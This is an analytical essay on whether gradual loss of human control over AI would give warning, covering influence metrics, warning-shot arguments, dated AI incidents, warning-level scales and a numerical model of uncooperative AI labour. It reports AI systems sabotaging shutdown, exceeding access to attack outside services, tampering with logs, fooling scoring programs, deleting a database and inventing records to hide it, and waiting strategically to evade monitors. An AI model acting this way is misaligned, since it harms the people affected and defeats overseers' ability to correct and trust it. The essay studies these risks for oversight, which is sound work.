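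Commenting on Kulveit's (2025) announcement of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual loss of human power could be good from an impartial ethical point of view if it happened peacefully. Industrialisation reduced the influence of the aristocracy, and few people now regret this. If AI systems became rich by trading legally, humans might hold a smaller share of the world's wealth and still be much better off than after a violent takeover. The comparison with the aristocracy is reasonable for wealth, but aristocrats became citizens of states that still needed people, and their descendants could vote. Kulveit's group doubts that humans would keep any similar protection. Even if Barnett is right, people would still need to watch the process to know that it remained peaceful.

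### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of how much influence people still have. Most of these measures would detect growing use of AI more reliably than a loss of control.

| Measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Share of income paid to workers | It can fall while people keep control as owners or voters |
| Share of major company decisions made by AI | A manager who approves every recommendation still counts as deciding |
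| Share of popular culture made by AI | People may still choose what gets made |
| Complexity of laws | Laws can become complex for many other reasons |
| How far voting and consultation change policy | It is close to effective control, but hard to measure |

Researchers have also tried to define influence mathematically. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets four tests for a measure of a person's power. The measure should not depend on assumptions about which goals are likely. It should exclude luck and count only what the person can steer, have a meaningful zero and maximum, and show how much power someone has lost.

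One measure, called POWER, averages how well someone could do across many possible goals. It fails the first two tests. A citizen who receives a large income whatever they do would score highly despite controlling nothing, and a measure of gradual disempowerment has to detect that case. Another measure, empowerment, captures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Someone whose eight options reliably lead to eight different futures has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of it, and someone whose options all lead to the same future has none. But choosing among eight wallpapers counts for as much as choosing among eight governments, because empowerment doesn't account for what people want.

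*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human influence on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). It acknowledges that this number doesn't measure how people share their influence or which decisions they can still contest. A country could keep the same score while control passed from millions of voters to a few officials.

Measuring individual conversations is more practical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real chatbot use, such as when someone ends up acting against their own values. It distinguishes this from the structural disempowerment that Kulveit's group describes, but connects the two. If teams of people and AI do work that reflects human values less well, and still outcompete people working alone, many small effects could add up to a large one. Records of conversations might show such a trend early, but they would not show whether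 a government could still overrule its advisers.

Direct tests would come closer to measuring effective control. A ministry could switch off its AI for a week each year and record which services its staff kept running. Auditors could also insert deliberate errors into AI recommendations and count how many officials caught, much as airports test luggage screeners. If officials caught 80 out of 100 one year and 40 the next, they would be losing the ability to supervise the system, even if its real advice was excellent. Counting rejected recommendations could not show this, because a low number might mean either that the advice was good or that nobody was reading it.

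These tests would detect growing dependence better than they would detect deception. A misaligned system that recognised a drill could allow the shutdown and refuse a real one later. The tests are also expensive, and a government under competitive pressure may be tempted to cancel them after several good results. An official who wanted good results could warn the staff beforehand, so the person running the tests should not be the one being assessed.

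## Whether smaller failures would give warning

Officials could rely less on drills if misaligned AI systems failed openly before any of them was dangerous enough to take control. The argument from continuous progress depends on such warning shots, which are visible, recoverable failures that reveal a danger before an unrecoverable failure occurs.

### The case for expecting warnings

If capability grows continuously, AI systems with a slim chance of taking over will exist before systems with a good chance. Some of the weak systems that want power should therefore try to get it and fail. Some will try because they misjudge their chances, and others may try because they expect their developers to replace them soon and decide that a poor chance is better than none.

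The argument gets stronger as the number of systems grows. Suppose 50 misaligned systems each have a 90% chance of waiting for a good opportunity. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 wait is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so at least one premature attempt is almost certain.

But the systems may not decide independently. If all 50 always reached the same decision, there would be a 90% chance that they all waited. Real systems would fall somewhere in between. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) similarly argues that ten equally reliable safety techniques protect no better than one if they always fail together.

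### Why capable systems might wait

A system that judges its chances well will rarely try to take control when it is likely to fail. Most failed attempts will therefore come from systems with poor judgement, which may also be the weaker ones. If so, people could see a few clumsy failures early on and then no more before an attempt succeeds.

Suppose every misaligned system goes rogue once it estimates its chance of success at above 60%, the cut-off in the earlier example based on Carlsmith's factors. The table covers five generations of 100 such systems. In one version, the typical error in a system's estimate is 30 percentage points in the first generation, then 20, 10, 3 and 3. In the other, it stays at 30 points.

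| Generation | True chance of success | Attempts if judgement improves | Attempts if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 15% | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | 50% | 0 | 37 |
| 5 | 65% | 95 | 57 |

Capability grows by the same steps whether or not judgement improves. If judgement doesn't improve, people see dozens of attempts before the fifth generation, and most of them fail. If it does, four attempts come early, from systems that had little chance of doing serious damage. Two quiet generations follow, and developers could easily conclude that their repairs had worked.

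So the two sides disagree mainly about whether AI systems' judgement of their chances of taking over will improve faster than the chances themselves. It might not, because a system has no past takeovers to learn from, and its chances depend on safeguards it may not know about and on how people would react when frightened. Human plotters face similar problems, as the many failed coups show. But customers want AI that can forecast well and recognise when a task is beyond it, so developers train for skills that a misaligned system could also use to decide when to act.

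### How good repairs could remove the clearest warnings

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano suggested that people may not respond to the danger until they get a clear warning shot. He also suggested that if they handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one. Similarly, if foresters put out every small fire, dead wood builds up, and the first fire to escape them can be enormous.

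Suppose AI systems cause 40 small failures a year, and each has a 5% chance of growing into a medium-sized failure that would alarm the public, for an average of two alarming failures a year. If companies catch nine out of ten small failures early, the public sees one alarming failure every five years on average. Whether people are safer depends on what the companies fixed. Removing the tendency that caused the small failures probably makes a catastrophe less likely too, but the tendency may remain if companies only prevent each specific failure from recurring.

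Failures may also become harder to fix. Christiano argued that suppressing influence-seeking systems requires understanding the situation better than they do, and that this advantage disappears as they become more capable.

Nobody should let small failures grow just to frighten the public. It would be better to learn from near misses, as aviation does. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report them to NASA in confidence, so regulators can learn without waiting for a crash. A similar system for AI could make up for the lack of medium-sized failures, if the people who have to pay for stronger safeguards find near misses convincing.

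### From an event to a response

A failure is useful as a warning only if people notice it, understand it and act on it in time. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an unusually well-documented example. Most of the dates below come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and the last comes from UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026).

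| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Activities leading up to the attack begin |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
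| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce two AI bills |

OpenAI took twelve days to discover what its agents were doing, and by then the victim had reported the attack. The company later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also found that unintended communication between agents had risen sharply during training. People who argue from continuous progress would expect this kind of gradual sign, but OpenAI described it only after the attack.

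Other incidents went unnoticed for longer. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found this only in August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some tests with internet access. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May and that independent researchers discovered the attack months later.

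People can also notice an event and misunderstand it. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) described the agents as trying to steal the answers to their test. Investigators later found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly looking for ways to fool the scoring program. That is more serious than stealing the answers to one test, because an agent that can fool whoever checks its work could do so on any task. Others treated the attack partly as publicity. A commentary in Lawfare denied that OpenAI had staged it, but argued that the company had benefited from the crisis by drawing attention to how powerful its models were.

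The political response was quick but incomplete. One of the two bills, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. But TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the published draft generally covers only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack helped to inspire the bill but happened during a test, so it might not have qualified for an emergency order. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators at a hearing on 30 September disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead.

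An organisation that can act alone has an easier task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own in July. It paused its riskiest tests of hacking ability, restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

### AI 2027 as a dated example

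*AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It describes the next few years almost month by month and has two endings. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, each of which helps develop the next. The table follows the ending in which humans lose.

| Date in the scenario | Event | Who has effective control |
|---|---|---|
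| Spring 2027 | As training continues, researchers catch a system called Agent-3 lying less often | Humans |
| September 2027 | Researchers find evidence that its successor, Agent-4, is misaligned | Humans |
| October 2027 | The evidence leaks to the press, but a committee of executives and officials narrowly votes to keep using Agent-4 | Humans, if they agree to act |
| End of 2027 | Agent-4 has built Agent-5 to serve its own goals, and Agent-5 has won influential supporters | Humans could regain it, at significant cost |
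| 2028–2029 | AI runs a booming economy and takes on a growing military role | Increasingly AI |
| Mid-2030 | AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons | AI |

The scenario gives no exact date for the loss of control, but 2028 is a reasonable reading. The mass deaths come about two years later. In the meantime, people lose jobs but live comfortably in a fast-growing economy. Unemployment and protests are visible from early on, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone could still overrule the AI.

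Humans get a warning in both of the scenario's endings, and the outcome depends on how they respond. Researchers notice that something is wrong with Agent-4 soon after it appears, and the public hears about it within weeks. The evidence is circumstantial, and the committee fears losing its lead over China. In one ending, it decides not to slow down, and humans lose control. In the other, the committee has the same evidence but votes to slow down. OpenBrain then replaces Agent-4 with systems that are easier to understand, and a small group of people keeps control.

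Agent-3's falling rate of lying illustrates the selection argument. Its developers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. It shows how people could lose control long before harm appears, but gives no evidence of how likely this is. Even at publication, 2027 was closer to the authors' most likely year than to the middle of their forecasts. At the end of 2025 they released a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than before, and in 2026 they moved their estimates earlier again. The events could happen in the same order on different dates, but slower progress would give people more time to act on a warning.

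### Misbehaviour seen by December 2026

AI systems had already misbehaved in tests and in real use before 2026. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, collects examples. In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether models would let a computer shut down while they were working on a task. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage but did not stop it in every model. That year a coding assistant deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. It then invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data.

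In May 2026, METR published a report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from isolated test environments, and some tried to hide what they had done.

In AISI's incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the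 maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

Anthropic's own search produced a far lower figure, about one case in 120 million transcripts. After finding the January incident, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and nothing else as serious. But it covered many kinds of transcripts, and in most of them the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything. A useful rate would be based only on occasions when a model could have misbehaved.

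These incidents support the case for warnings because systems far too weak to take over the world have misbehaved repeatedly, and people have found out. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) judges that current systems are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and notes that recent incidents left extensive evidence in the models' written reasoning and in computer logs.

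The documented failures are weaker evidence about systems that want lasting power. In the best-documented cases, the agents were mostly trying to complete a task or pass a test, so they had no reason to wait for years. A system that was waiting would not appear in these records, so we can't use them to determine whether any such systems exist. The failures are also mixed evidence on whether systems fail independently. Models from several companies have misbehaved, so no single company can hide the problem. But if models fail in similar ways because companies train them in similar ways, they might also learn to wait in similar ways.

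Agents may also be getting better at hiding what they do. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents worked on ways to tamper with the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that investigators studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, but people would have read the same records. One of the investigators has warned that later groups of agents might cover their tracks better, and that there may not be another warning as clear as this one.

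### Models that suspect they are being tested

Developers study misbehaviour mainly through tests, and models increasingly recognise them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that partly reveal a model's internal processing, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and this had affected something it did. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

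Awareness of being tested can make models behave better or worse, and these figures don't show which it did here. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the effect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that when OpenAI and Apollo Research tested several models in 2025, this awareness made covert misbehaviour less common. Good results in such tests may therefore overstate how well a model will behave in real use.

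AISI's incident points the other way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. A model that would never knowingly hurt anyone might attack people it believed were simulated, and the test would then make it look worse than it was. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it believes nothing is real. That seems wise, since a model that wrongly thinks it is in a simulation can do just as much damage.

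A good test result is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would behave dangerously in real use, and that a safe model passes a certain test 97% of the time. If a dangerous model can't recognise the test and passes 60% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 6%. If a dangerous model recognises the test and passes 99% of the time, a pass leaves the chance almost unchanged, at about 10%.

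This problem has already arisen. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). OpenBrain's researchers face nearly the same question about Agent-3. Someone who expects warnings can reasonably think that developers noticed a failure and largely fixed it, but someone persuaded by the selection argument would expect the same improvement if the models had merely become more cautious.

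Developers acknowledge some of this uncertainty. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment that shows up in its models across most situations. The limitations it lists include that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

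### Levels of warning and degrees of loss

Intelligence agencies watch for signs that an enemy is preparing to attack, such as troop movements. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this method to AI, using seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. The evidence for these indicators determines a warning level.

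| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Indicators appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several studies find the same indicator |
| 3 | Incidents in real use form a pattern, or two indicators appear together |
| 4 | Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, systems conceal what they do, and measurable harm has occurred |
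| 5 | Safeguards have broken down and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Measurable harm first appears at level 4 of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) explains that people can still correct course at level 3, but that this ability may start to break down at level 4. Anyone who waited for measurable harm before acting could therefore be too late. This ordering is a judgement built into the scale, and there are no data on past losses of control to test it.

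The levels are also hard to apply. The Hugging Face attack happened during a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But it affected a real company, involved concealment and probably showed at least three of the indicators, which suggests level 4. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar difficulty, because it depends on a line between testing and real use, and the agents crossed that line. The scale was published in February 2026 without a position on the level.

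A more basic limitation is that nearly all the indicators describe AI that misbehaves. If people handed one decision after another to AI systems that followed instructions exactly, the scale could stay at level 0 while human influence disappeared. One author says the most dangerous scenario is a loss of control too gradual to notice, but the scale is better suited to detecting rogue systems.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, classify losses of control by their severity and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They used economic impact as a proxy to place 12 scenarios from the literature on these scales.

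This classification helps officials avoid treating every malfunction as a catastrophe, but it sorts events by their consequences, and a system that had taken effective control and was waiting would have caused no economic damage yet. Stix and colleagues also leave gradual human disempowerment out of their analysis because it is so uncertain.

Their idea of a "state of vulnerability" is more useful as a warning. Society enters this state when AI systems have, or could independently obtain, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control if something triggered it. Officials can check some of this before anything goes wrong by listing which systems run power grids, what each is authorised to do and who could withdraw that authority. They don't need to know whether a system is misaligned, so the system cannot defeat the check simply by behaving well.

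Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies moved quickly to secure their tests after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI.

### Statistical signs before a tipping point

Ecologists have studied a different kind of warning sign, one that doesn't depend on knowing anyone's intentions. A lake can stay clear for years as fertiliser washes into it and then suddenly turn murky. Before some sudden changes like this, the lake recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, just as a ball takes longer to settle in a bowl that is getting shallower. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the evidence for such signs in *Nature* in 2009.

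A simple model explains what to measure. Let *x* be the lake's distance from its normal state, and let *a* be the share of a disturbance that remains after one month. Then

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* *x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*),

where *e* is a new random disturbance with variance σ². Each month's value resembles the last one more closely as *a* rises, and the variance of *x* is

σ² / (1 − *a*²).

If *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the variance becomes nearly eight times as large, although the disturbances are no bigger. The time it takes for half of a disturbance to disappear rises from one month to more than 13.

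The method would work, in principle, in Granovetter's model of a riot. With an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, fewer than 1% of people riot. If one extra person joins, about 21% of the effect remains after one round. With a standard deviation of 12, about 4% riot, which still looks harmless, but about 72% of the effect remains. The crowd is close to the point where almost everyone would join, and its slow recovery is a better sign of this than the number of rioters.

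Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the method on a real lake, using a similar lake nearby for comparison. They gradually added largemouth bass, a predatory fish, until bass dominated the food web. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

Governments could look for the same signs in their dependence on AI. A ministry could record how long it takes to restore normal service after each AI failure. If the recovery time for similar failures rose from two days to two weeks over a few years, the ministry would be losing its ability to cope, even if failures had become rarer.

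But the method misses some sudden changes. Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham showed in 2010 that some ecological models shift abruptly without any of the usual signs. A large enough shock can also push a stable system into a different state. AI systems that are waiting for a good opportunity are a harder case, because they might recover from every small disturbance as quickly as before. They would change their behaviour when their chance of success passed a cut-off, and their old behaviour need not become less stable first.

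False alarms are common too. A system's variance rises if disturbances get bigger, whether or not the system is near a tipping point. Counts of AI incidents can rise because people use AI more or look harder for problems. For example, Anthropic's count of unauthorised intrusions went from three to four in August because the company found an old one. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings warned in 2012 that researchers who study only systems that collapsed will find apparent warning signs in some that collapsed by chance.

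Short records make both kinds of error more likely. Suppose officials take a measurement every three months for ten years, and *a* rises from 0.5 in the first five years to 0.8 in the second five. The increase would be only about 1.3 times its typical error, so even after ten years, during which AI would have changed greatly, they could not be confident that *a* had really changed.

Even a fairly accurate alarm would usually be wrong if collapses were rare. Suppose it sounds before 80% of collapses and in 20% of stable periods, and that 5% of periods end in collapse. Only about one alarm in six would be correct. That might justify an investigation, but a government would find it much harder to justify shutting down AI systems that its economy depended on if about five in six shutdowns would be unnecessary.

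## A numerical model of gradual loss of control

In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a blog post that modelled how people might lose control of AI and what they would see along the way. Its main author, David Johnston, wanted to find out whether an early warning system for loss of control was feasible, and he puts little weight on the model's outputs as forecasts. The model is still a useful test of the argument from continuous progress, because in it AI labour grows smoothly and people lose control gradually.

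### Two pools of AI labour

The model covers only the AI labour that goes into building the next generation of AI. Some of this labour is cooperative, meaning that it makes future systems easier to oversee and correct, and the rest is uncooperative, meaning that it makes this harder. Each type tends to produce more of itself. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes the uncooperative side of this process as a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned AI agents influence the training of their successors or sabotage the tests meant to detect misalignment.

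Johnston counts uncooperative labour by task rather than by system, so if a system undermines oversight in one task out of 20, 5% of its labour is uncooperative. The outcome depends mainly on five quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share | Part of the AI labour that is uncooperative | 5% |
| Leakage | Part of human and cooperative AI work that produces uncooperative AI by accident | 6.2% |
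| Self-propagation | How well uncooperative labour reproduces itself, compared with cooperative labour | 1 (equally well) |
| Detection | Part of the uncooperative behaviour that monitoring covers | 50% |
| Repair | Part of the uncooperative behaviour that developers have both detected and fixed | 28% |

Detection improves as people and cooperative AI build better monitors. It gets worse as AI development becomes larger and more complicated, and as uncooperative systems find ways to hide.

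The model measures time by the growth of AI labour. One unit of time passes whenever AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7, which takes roughly seven months if AI labour doubles every five months. Takeoff speed then cancels out of the equations. The uncooperative share goes through the same values whether takeoff is fast or slow, but people have less time to react in a fast one. Takeoff speed would not cancel out if some part of oversight, such as human review, moved at a pace that did not depend on how fast AI labour grew.

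### One step of the calculation

Let *u* be the uncooperative share of existing AI labour and *n* the uncooperative share of newly produced labour. For each unit of time,

change in *u* = 1.75 × (*n* − *u*).

The share moves towards *n*, and the factor 1.75 reflects how quickly new systems replace old ones. The value of *n* comes from

*n* = (1 − *r*)(*L* + *ku*) / *F*,

where *L* is the amount of leakage, *k* is self-propagation, *r* is the repaired fraction and *F* is all the new labour produced.

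Johnston estimated that AI was speeding up developers by about 20%, so humans contribute five units of labour for every unit from AI. Adding the 0.95 units of cooperative AI labour gives 5.95 units, of which 6.2%, or 0.37 units, leaks. The uncooperative labour reproduces its own 0.05 units, for a total of 0.42. Repairs stop 28% of this and leave 0.30. Total new labour is 5.92 units, because repairs destroy some of the work they stop. So *n* is about 5.1%, and the uncooperative share rises by only about 0.2 percentage points per unit of time, because Johnston chose the leakage rate to make the present share roughly stable.

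The next table repeats the calculation for a time when AI labour has grown so much that human labour is negligible, first with the share still at 5% and then with it at the level where it settles.

| | Today | Human labour negligible | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Leakage, per unit of AI labour | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Self-propagation, per unit of AI labour | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
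| Fraction repaired | 28% | 28% | 19% |
| Uncooperative share of new labour | 5.1% | 8.0% | 25% |

Human work currently dilutes the uncooperative labour's efforts to reproduce itself. As that dilution fades, the uncooperative share of labour starts to rise, even though people are no more careless and AI systems no more devious than before. Johnston therefore predicts that the trend in observed misbehaviour will curve upwards if companies put no more effort into safety.

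### The central run and its tipping point

With Johnston's best guesses, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and settles near 25%. Meanwhile, the detection rate falls from 50% to about 34%, so the misbehaviour that developers observe rises from 2.5% of tasks to about 8%. People in this run would see the change but underestimate it, because the true share grows fivefold while the observed share grows a little over threefold.

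The result is very sensitive to self-propagation. Solving the equations for other values gives these long-run shares:

| Self-propagation | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 16% |
| 1.00 | 25% |
| 1.03 | about 35% |
| 1.04 | 100% |

An increase of 3 to 4% is enough to change the outcome of the central run to full takeover. This is a threshold effect like the one in Granovetter's model of crowds. Below the threshold, repairs eventually balance the growth of uncooperative labour. Above it, they never do, because more uncooperative labour worsens detection, which reduces repairs.

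The takeover can still be slow after the threshold is crossed. With self-propagation at 1.04, AI labour would have to double well over 100 times for the uncooperative share to rise from 25% to 50%. No economy could supply that much growth. The tipping point therefore describes where the equations eventually lead, and for decades a world slightly above it would look almost the same as a world slightly below it.

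Johnston treats any share above 10% as high risk and cares little about the difference between 25% and 100%. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, as he says, but his caution about higher shares is sensible because the model leaves out much of what would happen at those levels.

### How quickly control slips

The key date in the model is parity, when AI labour equals human labour and AI doubles the speed of AI research. The central run reaches it in about a year. Nothing special happens at parity. The uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years later and takes more than five years after parity to pass 20%.

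Johnston also ran the model hundreds of times with values drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible. Most failures were faster than in the central run. Half of the runs that ended above 20% passed that level within about 1.4 years of parity. The fastest quarter did so within five months and the fastest tenth at around parity, while the slowest quarter took more than three years. All these times depend on the assumption that AI labour keeps doubling every five months.

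A legislature might manage to respond within three years, but hardly within five months.

### What would keep the share below 10%

Several changes to the central run would each be enough on their own.

| Change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Less leakage from AI labour | About half the central estimate |
| Weaker self-propagation | About 30% below that of cooperative labour |
| More monitoring, or monitoring that turns out to be easier | About 3 times as effective |
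| Faster repair of known problems | About 6 times as fast |

Companies could pay for the last two. Johnston suggests, with many caveats, that they should spend about three times as much on safety. Faster repair has sharply diminishing returns, because developers can fix only what they have detected. Even near-instant repair would leave about 8% of AI labour uncooperative.

The run would still end near 25% if the share started lower or human developers made fewer mistakes, because human labour eventually has almost no effect. So to make the transition safe, developers have to keep detecting and repairing misbehaviour after they hand over most of the research, even if the systems are well-behaved on the day of the handover.

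The outlook is much better if most misbehaviour never spreads. Johnston thinks very little of today's misbehaviour is self-propagating, but he counts all of it as such because he expects more of it to become so. If only a tenth were self-propagating, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. Present evidence suggests low numbers. UK AISI, for example, detected no model sabotaging research in its unprompted tests, although it describes its results on sabotage as mixed.

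### Whether people could tell which path they were on

In Johnston's random runs, 35% of worlds ended well, meaning the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long run. He then asked how much an observer could learn by checking whether observed misbehaviour was above or below its present level.

| When the observer checks | Worlds that end well if misbehaviour is at or below today's level | Worlds that end well if it is above |
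|---|---|---|
| AI labour equals human labour | 60% | 29% |
| AI labour is five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

The check works because uncooperative systems have to operate for some time before they develop new methods of evasion, and at first these methods make detection only slightly harder than complexity already makes it. Observed misbehaviour therefore usually rises when actual misbehaviour does.

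A bad reading at parity, however, provides little information, because it raises the chance of a bad outcome only from 65% to 71%. The figures also imply that a government that acted on every bad reading would act in about four out of five worlds, including most of those that end well.

The later check is better, but it comes about a year after parity. By then, more than a quarter of the runs that eventually pass 20% have already passed it.

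A clean record doesn't guarantee safety either. For every good path in the sample, there is a bad path whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely. Two points is large relative to the starting level of 2.5%, so a very accurate audit might tell some of these pairs apart. Real audits are far less accurate. Johnston's own range for today's observed rate is 1 to 5%.

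Very bad readings are more useful. If developers observed misbehaviour in 20% of tasks, the true share would be above 10%. By parity, about a third of the sampled paths are more than one percentage point away from every good path. Observation in this model can therefore justify alarm in some worlds, but it can't justify relaxing in any of them.

### A sudden rise that people see and a gradual one they miss

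The argument from continuous progress assumes that gradual change is easier to see than sudden change. Johnston found that the opposite can be true.

Suppose monitors detect 10% of uncooperative behaviour, and the uncooperative share of AI behaviour jumps from 5% to 50% within a month. Observed misbehaviour rises from 0.5% to 5% before the new systems have had time to find better ways of hiding it. If they then reduce detection to 1%, observed misbehaviour returns to 0.5%, but developers have a record of the temporary rise. Now suppose the share climbs to 50% over several years while detection falls in inverse proportion, from 10% to 1%. Observed misbehaviour stays at 0.5% throughout, leaving no rise for developers to notice.

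Johnston made a similar comparison using *AI 2027*, in which Agent-3 is misaligned but doesn't scheme against the company, while its successor, Agent-4, does. He represented this change as a jump in leakage to 90%. In a second run, he kept leakage at about 47% throughout. Both runs begin with observed misbehaviour at 2.5% and end in almost complete takeover by the time AI labour is 100 times human labour. Observed misbehaviour shows a clear hump in the run with the jump, but no obvious signature in the run with constant leakage.

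The smooth run needs extreme starting conditions, in which monitors detect only about 7% of uncooperative behaviour and the uncooperative share is already near 40% today. Johnston thinks detection is at least 30% and offers this run only as an illustration. In his central run, which is just as smooth, observed misbehaviour more than triples. So gradual change is hard to see when detection is very poor from the start, but otherwise it can be fairly visible.

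Detection may not be as good as he thinks. His lower limit comes mainly from experiments in which monitors tried to catch AI agents carrying out hidden side tasks. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The detection rate could be far below 30% for systems that conceal their aims well. A present-day share of 40% is still very hard to believe.

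People can also see a trace without understanding it as a warning. In *AI 2027*, the company's probes flag Agent-4, but they also give false positives, and the staff can't rule out that every flag is false.

The scenario's Agent-4 also does most of its tasks as instructed. It holds back only on the small part of safety research that might expose it and research that would lead to its replacement. Johnston describes it as close to 100% uncooperative because it cares so little about what people want, but his model counts behaviour task by task. Counted that way, Agent-4 might be uncooperative in only a few tasks out of a hundred, and the hump would be much smaller.

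The comparison also gives a rough idea of what recovery would require. With leakage at 90%, monitoring and repair would both have to become about 30 times as effective to hold the uncooperative share near 10%. In the ending of *AI 2027* where humans keep control, by Johnston's reading, the company slows its progress to about a tenth and spends about ten times as much on safety. If effectiveness rises with the square root of spending, these changes together give 10 × √10, or about 32 times. This is close to the required 30, but he warns that the scenario's text doesn't determine his numbers, and that leakage of 80% or 99% would have given very different answers.

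### Smoothness by construction

Control declines smoothly in this model because Johnston kept the rates of leakage, self-propagation and repair constant. If leakage jumps, as in his version of *AI 2027*, failure is abrupt, so the smooth runs are not evidence that a real loss of control would be gradual.

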